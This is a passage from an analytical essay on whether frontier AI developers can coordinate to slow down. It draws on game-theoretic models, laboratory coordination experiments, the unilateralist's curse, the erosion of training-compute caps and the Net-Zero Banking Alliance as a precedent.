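At intermediate levels of trust, modest improvements in monitoring can do harm because they might encourage companies to wait for each other. When a company can find out sooner that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for that news before stopping itself. This temptation to wait can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Stopping becomes self-enforcing again only when detection is fast enough.

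### Keeping pace with safety

A company can rarely stop for good, and Amodei's plan does not ask for that. In a second model, from the economists Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like.

Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Each company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the chance per unit of time (the hazard rate) rises or stays level as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

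Until then, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing together along the safety threshold at speed *g*. A company that is ahead may first wait for its rival to catch up.

Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than pacing does. Each company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, so if both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth the danger even for the two companies together, and only racing is an equilibrium. But a company that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress hurts it in either case, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds this larger amount. Between the two limits,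 both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The table applies these limits to two speeds of safety progress, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39 per cent chance of disaster in a year. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
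|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the companies race if safety work advances at half their top speed and pace if it advances at nine-tenths. Faster safety work favours pacing because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does patience if the hazard grows with the gap.

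In the middle column, both companies would be better off pacing, and both know it, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which one company starts slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down would be more profitable than racing if the rival paced after catching up. Each company in this model knows the other's preferences, but a company that slows down can speed up again. Slowing down therefore doesn't commit it to pacing, and its rival may take the lead.

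A company's starting point also affects whether it will slow down. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up so much growth, and staying exposed to danger for so long, that it prefers to keep racing. This can happen even if the same company would have kept pace with safety from a safer starting point. Companies might therefore keep to a speed limit willingly only if it comes early.

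### Models that nobody outside can see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each company see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A company that has promised to pace its development can then race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, the cheater has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing at the same speed. A longer delay produces a larger lead and makes cheating more tempting.

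If the hazard is low, companies do not pace, however short the delay. If it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay because a secret lead is not worth the danger. At hazards in between, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table's first row and a discount rate of 3, the companies can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Both companies racing remains an equilibrium, however long the delay.

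This gives companies a selfish reason to admit outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the delay, making pacing possible where secrecy would otherwise prevent it. Their result supports the order of Amodei's plan, which puts evaluators before shared limits. The caution from *Racing to Ruin* still applies, since faster news about a rival can also encourage a company to wait for the rival to move first.

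The model is heavily simplified. It has no new entrants and no government. Development costs nothing, so a pause saves a company no money, whereas real training runs are very expensive. Safety advances at a fixed speed that the companies can't change, although real companies do much of the safety research themselves and might do more during a slowdown. Both companies also agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it, which real companies may dispute. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

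### Should it be easy for a few powerful people?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while their companies race to build it. She describes them as rich, clever and extremely well connected, and asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked it over and decided they wanted one. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she sees no reason to assume that he couldn't be persuaded or would endanger his own country.

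The models give her a good deal of support. None of them shows that two companies that fear a disaster enough must race. In the 70 per cent example, the executives would need only 40 per cent confidence in each other, and they might well gain it from a conversation. They could create common knowledge of their views by stating them in public. By September, as Fudenberg and Koh report, all four had voiced support for pacing the frontier.

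However, Grace's question assumes that the executives already want a mutual pause. Whether they do depends on how large each thinks the danger is, and two people who both call it "huge" may have different estimates in mind. In the two-developer example, an executive who puts the risk at 70 per cent wants to be safe if his rival is. One who puts it at 50 per cent, which most people would also call huge, does better by being unsafe whatever his rival does. If these two met, they would discover a conflict of interest rather than solve a coordination problem.

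Grace also expects that the companies could work out verification and policing. They may be able to, but the models suggest they would have to do so before the pause, because when the hazard is in the middle range, whether the pause holds may depend on what each company can see of the other's unreleased AI systems. The models also treat each company as a single person, but a chief executive needs the cooperation of a board, investors and staff, some of whom may think the danger is smaller than he does. Antitrust law may also restrict what he can agree with competitors.

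China's leader would face the same calculation as the executives. Even if Grace is right that he can be persuaded of the danger, he would also need some confidence that the American companies had stopped.

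## How does the difficulty grow with the number of developers?

If a rule works only when every developer complies, each additional developer is one more that might break it. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. Multiplying these chances together gives a 53 per cent chance that six developers all comply, and a 12 per cent chance for twenty. For ten developers to have a 90 per cent chance of all complying, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of complying.

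The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to keep the rule. In the two-developer example, when the maximum risk was 70 per cent, a company did better by being safe if it was more than 40 per cent sure that its rival would be safe too. When the maximum risk was 55 per cent, it had to be more than 85 per cent sure. If the company instead has nine rivals, and a single unsafe one does it as much damage as the lone rival did, it must be more than 40 per cent sure at the higher risk that all nine will be safe. That takes about 90 per cent confidence in each. At the lower risk, the confidence needed in each rival rises from 85 per cent to about 98 per cent.

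| Developers | Chance that all comply, at 0.9 each | Confidence needed in each rival (70% risk) | Confidence needed in each rival (55% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 40% | 85% |
| 3 | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| 6 | 53% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 95% | 99% |

The confidence needed rises fastest when there are few developers. At a risk of 70 per cent, the confidence needed more than doubles as the number of developers grows from two to six, then rises only 12 percentage points more from six to twenty.

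### Shared pressures

Real developers' decisions are correlated because they compete for the same customers and investors, some answer to the same government, and they watch one another. Suppose a boom in demand comes one year in five. Each of six developers complies with probability 0.975 in an ordinary year and 0.6 in a boom year. Each still complies 90 per cent of the time on average, but all six comply together 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if they decided independently, because the failures are concentrated in boom years.

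A rule that could survive a few breaches is less likely to work if developers tend to act alike. Suppose ten developers each comply with probability 0.8, and the rule needs only six to comply. It works 97 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they always act alike.

When one developer holds back, another can also be tempted to break the rule, because there is more of the market to take. In the extreme case, no two developers ever break the rule at the same time. If six developers each comply 90 per cent of the time, their violations then add up to 60 per cent of the time, and all six comply together only 40 per cent of the time.

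Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's two-company race tended to copy their rivals, but copying explains only a little of what they did. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on the same players' choices. The model predicted a player's next choice only slightly better than chance, even using the rival's last move and four other facts about the race.

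### How many breaches a rule can survive

Some constraints fail if even one developer breaks them. A halt to training is close to this, because one capable developer that carries on can defeat it. If ten developers each have an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of one another, there is only an 11 per cent chance that all ten comply.

Other constraints work without everyone taking part, like the harbour that stayed clear with up to ten free riders. If eight developers out of ten are enough, the same developers succeed 68 per cent of the time. Each developer also needs less confidence in the others. If the company with nine rivals could tolerate one unsafe rival, it would need to be about 79 per cent sure of each instead of 90, or 92 per cent instead of 98 at the lower risk.

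With a third sort of constraint, each developer that complies adds to the benefit. If eight companies in ten guard their models against theft, those eight companies' models are harder to steal. The benefit does not collapse when some developers fail to comply, and developers who are each 80 per cent reliable deliver 80 per cent of it on average.

If a rule needs a fixed share of developers to comply, having more developers can make a low threshold easier to reach and a high one harder. Suppose again that each complies with probability 0.8. If the rule needs 60 per cent of developers, the chance that it works rises from 97 per cent with ten developers to 99 per cent with twenty. If it needs 90 per cent, the chance falls from 38 per cent to 21 per cent. This happens because the share that complies tends to be closer to 80 per cent in a larger group.

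The arithmetic leaves out differences between developers. A training cap may survive if a developer years behind the leaders breaks it, but could collapse if even one leader does.

### The weakest member in the laboratory

Economists study weakest-member problems with a simple game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player's payoff rises with the lowest number picked in the group and falls with the player's own number. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), pays each player 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by picking a lower number than everyone else, so this is a coordination game, and the only obstacle to everyone picking 7 is doubt about what the others will pick.

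If a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1, he should pick 7 only if he is at least 50 per cent sure that all of them will pick 7. With one partner, he needs to be at least 50 per cent sure of that person, but in a group of fourteen he needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other thirteen.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the original experiments in 1990, with payoffs 40 cents higher. Weber reports that they tested seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and that the lowest number in every group was 1 from the fourth round on. Of 14 pairs who stayed together throughout, 12 reached 7.

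Weber combines these results with those of later studies. By the fifth round, 86 per cent of 37 pairs had a lowest number of 7, but only 18 per cent of 27 groups of three did. None of the 24 groups of six or more had a lowest number above 3. Most of the decline therefore came with the third person, and groups of six had little room to do worse. Large groups that had fallen to 1 did not recover on their own in later rounds, which suggests that a failed attempt at a joint change could make the next one harder.

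The players were strangers who could not speak to one another, and they had less than a dollar at stake in each round. The heads of AI companies can talk to one another. In other experiments that Weber cites, talking helped small groups, but large groups still found coordination difficult.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber asked how large firms and communities coordinate if large groups in the laboratory can't. His answer is that they start small. He assembled twelve students at a time and let only two of them play at first. The others joined in stages, on a schedule everyone had seen in advance, until all twelve were playing.

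In some sessions, the newcomers had watched the earlier rounds and knew every result. Several of these groups kept their lowest number above 1 as they grew to twelve members, and some kept it at 7. In other sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing the earlier results. None of those groups kept their lowest number above 1, and neither did any of the five groups that started with twelve members. Groups therefore kept the number above 1 as they grew only when the newcomers knew the group's record and the existing members knew that they did.

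This seems encouraging for a plan that starts with a few willing developers. But the ten students who were waiting could not hurt the two who were playing, whereas two developers that cap their training have no such protection from eight others that keep racing. Slow growth suits a rule that benefits its first members, such as admitting outside evaluators. It could also suit a training cap if the first members were far enough ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States and China are a couple of years ahead of everyone else, which would give them some time to bring in others.

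Large groups can also form by themselves. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave a group or merge it with another, and made larger groups more rewarding. In most sets of players, large groups that coordinated well came to prevail. They grew from small "seed" groups, whose members played the highest number and trusted one another not to panic at an occasional dip. But leaving a group protects a player from careless partners, while a developer that leaves an agreement can still face the danger its rivals create.

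### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A different set of experiments tested groups of ten that had to reach a threshold together. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Germany. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and could buy ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

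An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. In these two versions, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Each of the two failed groups fell short because one player gave far less than promised, so even here the outcome could depend on the member who gave least.

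Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain. After everyone had paid, a computerised wheel set it somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. All 20 groups that played this version suffered the loss. The players proposed higher targets than before but bought only about half as many chips, and most gave less than they had pledged.

The reason is that when the threshold is uncertain, no single chip is sure to prevent disaster. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have bought 135, a player's 15th chip prevents a loss of €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Together with the €0.05 that every chip pays back, a €1 chip returns €0.20. Each player would therefore rather let somebody else buy it, which turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

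The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return and saves €15 divided by the width of the range, so it is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ranges narrower and wider than that.

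| Where the threshold could lie | Groups of ten that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, much as the theory predicts. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites earlier work in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain one.

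Ten people could coordinate well on a clear target, although groups of six failed in the number-picking game. The stakes probably explain only part of the difference. By rough arithmetic, a player in the chip game did better on average by buying an equal share than by buying nothing if he was at least 35 per cent sure that the other nine would deliver, which is not far below the 50 per cent needed in Weber's game. The chip players could also exchange pledges, and they had an obvious fair share to pledge.

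Frontier developers could copy both of those features, but the known threshold would be harder to copy because nobody knows how much training would make an AI system catastrophic. A treaty can set an exact limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but the danger does not begin exactly there, and a company that trains a slightly larger model may reason that it has added only a little risk. Exceeding the limit makes a company abruptly worse off only if someone punishes it for doing so. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate change, recommending enforcement because fear of an uncertain tipping point does not deter countries enough.

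### Races with three, four and five companies

None of these experiments is about AI companies. Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, extended the AI race to as many as five companies, but in each race copies of one small OpenAI language model played all the companies.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
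| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often with four companies, but neither showed a steady trend, and the models differed far more from each other than either did across group sizes. Pham and colleagues caution against attributing the variation across group sizes to the number of companies, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the written instructions. There was also no matching race with two companies, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

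The language models are also poor stand-ins for firms. When Pham and colleagues checked whether a different small model understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. In the models they tested with different personalities, one sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks could change the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas a company's board presumably would not change its strategy because of one sentence. We can therefore learn little from these races about whether five firms would find restraint harder than three.

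### The most optimistic judge

Having more developers can cause trouble even when they do not compete and care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member acts if they think the action would do good. If the action is harmful, a single member who is too optimistic can bring about the harm, even if most members recognize the danger.

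One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest.

In the mathematical version, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If each member has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four members and 82 per cent with ten.

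For AI, the action might be training or releasing a model that most developers consider too dangerous. If ten developers judge it separately, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all of them, even if the other nine have carefully considered the model and agree that it is too dangerous.

The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues recall the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel would release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world wept for him. All did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. Similarly, a training cap that needs every developer's signature can fail even if it is a good idea, because the developer with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it takes effect.

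Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can share their evidence, which may bring their estimates closer together. Each can also consider what they should believe if they were the only one in favour, and require a more favourable estimate before acting. Or they can agree to follow a majority vote. In the example with a true value of −1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five members acting separately takes the harmful action, while a majority vote would wrongly approve it only about 3 per cent of the time.

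A vote among AI companies would be less reliable than that. The calculation assumes the members' errors are independent, but companies that rely on the same tests may all make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project was a bad idea. Someone who considers frontier AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. The vote would also exclude the public, who would bear much of the risk.

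One objection is that individuals who ignored the majority produced many of the advances people now value. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little more defiance did good. Neither reply settles how much deference AI developers owe one another. But the objection is weaker when an action could cause an irreversible disaster, since a group that wrongly waits can usually act later.

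### Are there few enough developers already?

These difficulties matter less if the number of developers is small, and few companies can train models at the frontier. Katja Grace's hopeful argument about coordination concerns the heads of four of them, and Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company could soon catch up if the Americans paused. So at least five companies could undo a shared limit by refusing it. The true number depends on how far behind a company can be and still matter. A two-month pause might need only the leaders, whereas a halt lasting decades would also have to bind later entrants.

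Coordination is much easier among five developers than among twenty. If each of five companies is independently 90 per cent reliable, all five comply 59 per cent of the time. In the race example, a company with four rivals needs to be about 80 per cent sure of each if the risk is 70 per cent, and 96 per cent sure if the risk is 55 per cent. Five chief executives can also negotiate in person, and each would know whose promises they were relying on.

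But in the laboratory, even groups of three, fewer than the five companies here, usually failed to reach the best outcome when members did not communicate. The groups of ten that succeeded had a clear target and a fair share that each member could pledge. So the small number of companies supports Grace's optimism mainly if they can first agree on what each must do, which is difficult while they disagree about where the danger begins.

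The bargaining could involve even fewer parties. If the American and Chinese governments can each bind the companies in their own country, two parties could make the agreement. A few chip suppliers might also be able to impose conditions on every developer that needs their products. In either case, all the companies would still have to comply.

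## Once everyone has changed, does the change last?

Suppose all the frontier developers have adopted a new rule, and then one goes back to its old practice while the others keep the rule. If that developer loses by going back, the developers needed to coordinate the change only once. If it gains, the rule needs continuing enforcement.

Whether the change lasts may depend on whether others would notice someone going back. After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, a driver who went back to the left was in danger whether or not anyone noticed. A company that breaks a contract may lose only if it gets caught, so how long the contract holds depends on how good the inspections are. Factories in China could profit from making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, years after a worldwide ban because they did it in secret.

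### A standard, a cap and a pause

Suppose AI companies agree on a common format for messages between their AI agents. If one company goes back to its own format, its agents can no longer communicate with anyone else's, and its customers notice on the first day, so nobody has to inspect companies for compliance. The exception is a company so large that the others would switch to its format rather than lose contact with its customers.

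A developer that exceeds a cap on training compute while its rivals comply gets the most capable model on the market. Its advantage is greatest when every rival complies, because then none has a model to match, and it keeps the advantage if nobody detects the training run. A developer that thinks exceeding the cap is dangerous enough would still expect to lose by doing so, but one that thinks it less dangerous would expect to gain.

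A pause leaves the same temptation, which can grow over time. Chips and published methods keep improving, so a company that restarts after a year can make more progress in a month than it could have when it stopped. A fixed end date adds to the problem, because a company that restarts a week early gets a week's lead, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to restart even earlier. The companies could instead agree to resume only when their models are safe enough, but they may disagree about when that is. A company can also drop its promise openly, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its own pledge to pause.

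### A temporary bonus

If a rule passes the test, a temporary push might establish it for good. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested this with students in Barcelona and Cleveland, grouped into 58 "firms" of four employees for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours without consulting the others, then saw what everyone had chosen. An employee received 200 points, lost 5 for each hour he worked hard, and gained a bonus for each hour chosen by the member who worked hard the least. As in Weber's number-picking game, the lowest choice limited everyone's bonus.

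For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points an hour. Each employee earned 240 points if all four worked 40 hours and 200 if nobody worked hard. But an employee whose colleagues had not been working hard needed to be 83 per cent sure that all three would join him before he started. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee who was doing no hard work.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 of the firms. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of them, and all four employees were working 40 hours in 22. The firms that stayed at 6 points did not improve. A large increase worked no better than a small one, so the bonus probably mattered mainly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same time.

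In the last ten rounds, 19 of the firms that had been on 14 points had their bonus cut. The average lowest effort rose in the firms cut to 10 points. In the ten firms cut back to 6, it dropped sharply, though not to its original level. Eight of those ten had escaped zero effort before the cut. Two of the eight stayed at 40 hours. In the other six, at least one employee cut back immediately. Two of those six recovered because the remaining employees kept working hard until the others came back, while four declined because more employees responded by cutting their own effort.

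Brandts and Cooper say in the abstract of the version published in 2006 that reducing the incentives had "little effect on behavior". That description fits the 2004 data better for the cut to 10 points than for the cut to 6.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. In a firm where everyone works 40 hours, an employee who alone drops to 30 sees his earnings fall from 400 to 350 at a bonus of 10 points, and from 240 to 230 at a bonus of 6. High effort is therefore self-enforcing at both bonuses. But an employee who expects a colleague to slack does better by slacking too. At a bonus of 10, he should keep working hard if he is at least 50 per cent sure that the other three will. At 6, he has to be at least 83 per cent sure. If he works 40 hours while a colleague does nothing, he earns nothing. A self-enforcing arrangement can therefore still collapse if each party would lose little by leaving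 but a great deal by staying after others leave.

This result also applies to technical standards, because a company that abandons a standard while the others keep it also loses. Governments could subsidise the switch for a few years and then stop, provided the standard was clearly worth keeping by then. A pause is more like a firm in which an employee earns more by slacking while the others work. If governments paid companies to pause and then stopped paying, each company would do better by restarting, however well they had all cooperated until then.

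Temporary payments could still help a pause if they left behind something lasting, such as monitoring equipment in data centres or outside evaluators inside the companies. Visibility also mattered in a related laboratory experiment, in which Brandts and Cooper found that firms were much less likely to recover when employees could see only the lowest effort than when they could see everyone's.

### How a fixed cap weakens

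A cap on training compute becomes less effective over time even if every developer obeys it, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, 100 times a cap of 10²⁴, the example threshold in the draft superintelligence agreement. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, it is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, and below the cap before the end of the third. The number of years needed to close a 100-fold gap is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

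| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis of the estimate | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older estimate, for models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Central estimate from a 2025 statistical model | 2.6 |
| 16 times | Median across capability levels, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | Weighted average across the same levels | 1.1 |

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They combine results from 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and assume that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. Here *F* is the compute used in training, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute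 needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Small changes in *k* make a large difference because *k* is the divisor in that exponent. Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two imply improvement by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, and the third implies a factor of 20. The full range of their estimates runs from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

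The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement. The author uses a simpler method, finding the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far and measuring how fast that minimum fell. The results range from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. At rates in that range, the capability would take between 10 months and six and a half years to come under the cap. The post also reports the older threefold estimate, which covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

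Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. If that guess is right, the cap in the example would last two years.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. It scores 146 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Its training run used about four times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ would allow. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within that cap in less than ten months.

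A cap may still weaken more slowly than the table suggests. All these rates come from an industry that was racing, where researchers were free to publish and run large experiments. The draft agreement would restrict that research. Some improvements also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. If much of the progress is like this, developers limited to small runs will miss part of it.

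Developers can also save compute by training a model on the output of an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Under a cap, developers could still train small models on the output of large ones built before it took effect, but they would have no new, larger models to learn from. A cap should therefore limit new capabilities more effectively than those that existing models already have.

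A cap on training compute does not count the computing a model does when it answers a question. Recent models reason at length before answering, which lets them do more without a larger training run. A developer could raise a model's performance this way and stay within the cap.

### Lowering the cap

To keep the capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in about two years and seven months. The draft agreement allows anyone to train a model below 10²² without permission, so that threshold would have to fall as well.

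The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to come down. The 16 H100s that anyone may own would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After one year of sixfold improvement, they could match that run's result in eight months, and after two years in about six weeks. Each time the limits came down, inspectors would have to watch more people, including universities and small companies whose work had been legal the year before.

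The parties could lower the cap by a fixed factor every year to avoid renegotiating it. But they would have to choose the factor without knowing how fast efficiency would improve. If they lowered the cap sixfold each year and efficiency improved sixteenfold, developers could still reach the capability without exceeding the cap in under five years. If efficiency improved only threefold, the cap would be eight times stricter than necessary after three years, and developers would have good reason to complain.

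Otherwise, somebody must decide on each revision. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent to a change, so that the agreement can be updated quickly. This seems sensible, since a government that accepted a limit of 10²⁴ might refuse one of 10²² and could delay everyone else if it had a veto. The drawback is that most members would have to accept limits set by a few powerful governments, and some might leave.

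### Developers who never agreed

A cap or pause can also weaken because more developers become capable. Many newcomers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

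Four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares when closed and open models first reached the same scores on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests, which developers cannot easily train for. The gap on practical work may be larger still, though technical faults at the companies that host open models could have lowered some of the private scores.

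Either estimate is short compared with a halt that might last decades. If today's leaders stopped, open developers carrying on at the same pace would catch up within a year. They also use much less compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. It took perhaps a tenth of the compute, although Epoch marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

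Developers who are behind might not keep up that pace without leaders to follow. Some of their progress comes from imitating the leaders' methods or training on their models' output, and both sources would run out if the leaders stopped. A four-month lag therefore measures how quickly others can follow, and overtaking may take much longer. Even so, the companies that had stopped would have more reason to restart as their lead shrank. A pact among American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. An agreement that included the Chinese government could, but nobody can recall the models those two companies have already released, and a newcomer in another country could build on them.

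### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks tried to sustain a voluntary rule in a competitive industry, and their attempt lasted four and a half years. Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. They had reason to act together, because a bank that refuses to finance an oil project achieves little if another bank steps in. At its height the alliance had more than 140 members, including the six largest American banks.

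The American banks were uneasy well before they left. In 2022 several of them threatened to quit the wider coalition that the alliance belonged to, because they feared lawsuits over stricter limits on fossil-fuel finance. The coalition loosened its ties to the UN campaign behind those limits. That October, 19 state attorneys general began investigating the six banks over their membership. Republicans in Congress accused climate alliances in the financial industry of acting as a cartel.

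Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had all followed by 7 January. Canada's largest banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in March.

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the terms so that they no longer had to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and could aim for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. At the end of August the alliance suspended its work and asked its members to vote on its future. On 3 October it announced that it was closing, though banks could still use its guidance on setting climate targets.

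Political and legal pressure explains the timing better than competition for loans does. Banks outside the alliance could have taken its members' oil and gas business at any time since 2021, but the large American banks stayed until the election. They then left within about a month of one another. The big European banks, whose governments were less hostile to climate policy, stayed until the summer.

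The banks also seem unlikely to have lost many loans because of their membership. *Business as Usual* (2024), a study of European lending by the economists Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments had cut credit to high-emission industries no more than other banks had. If American members behaved similarly, they had little business to regain by leaving.

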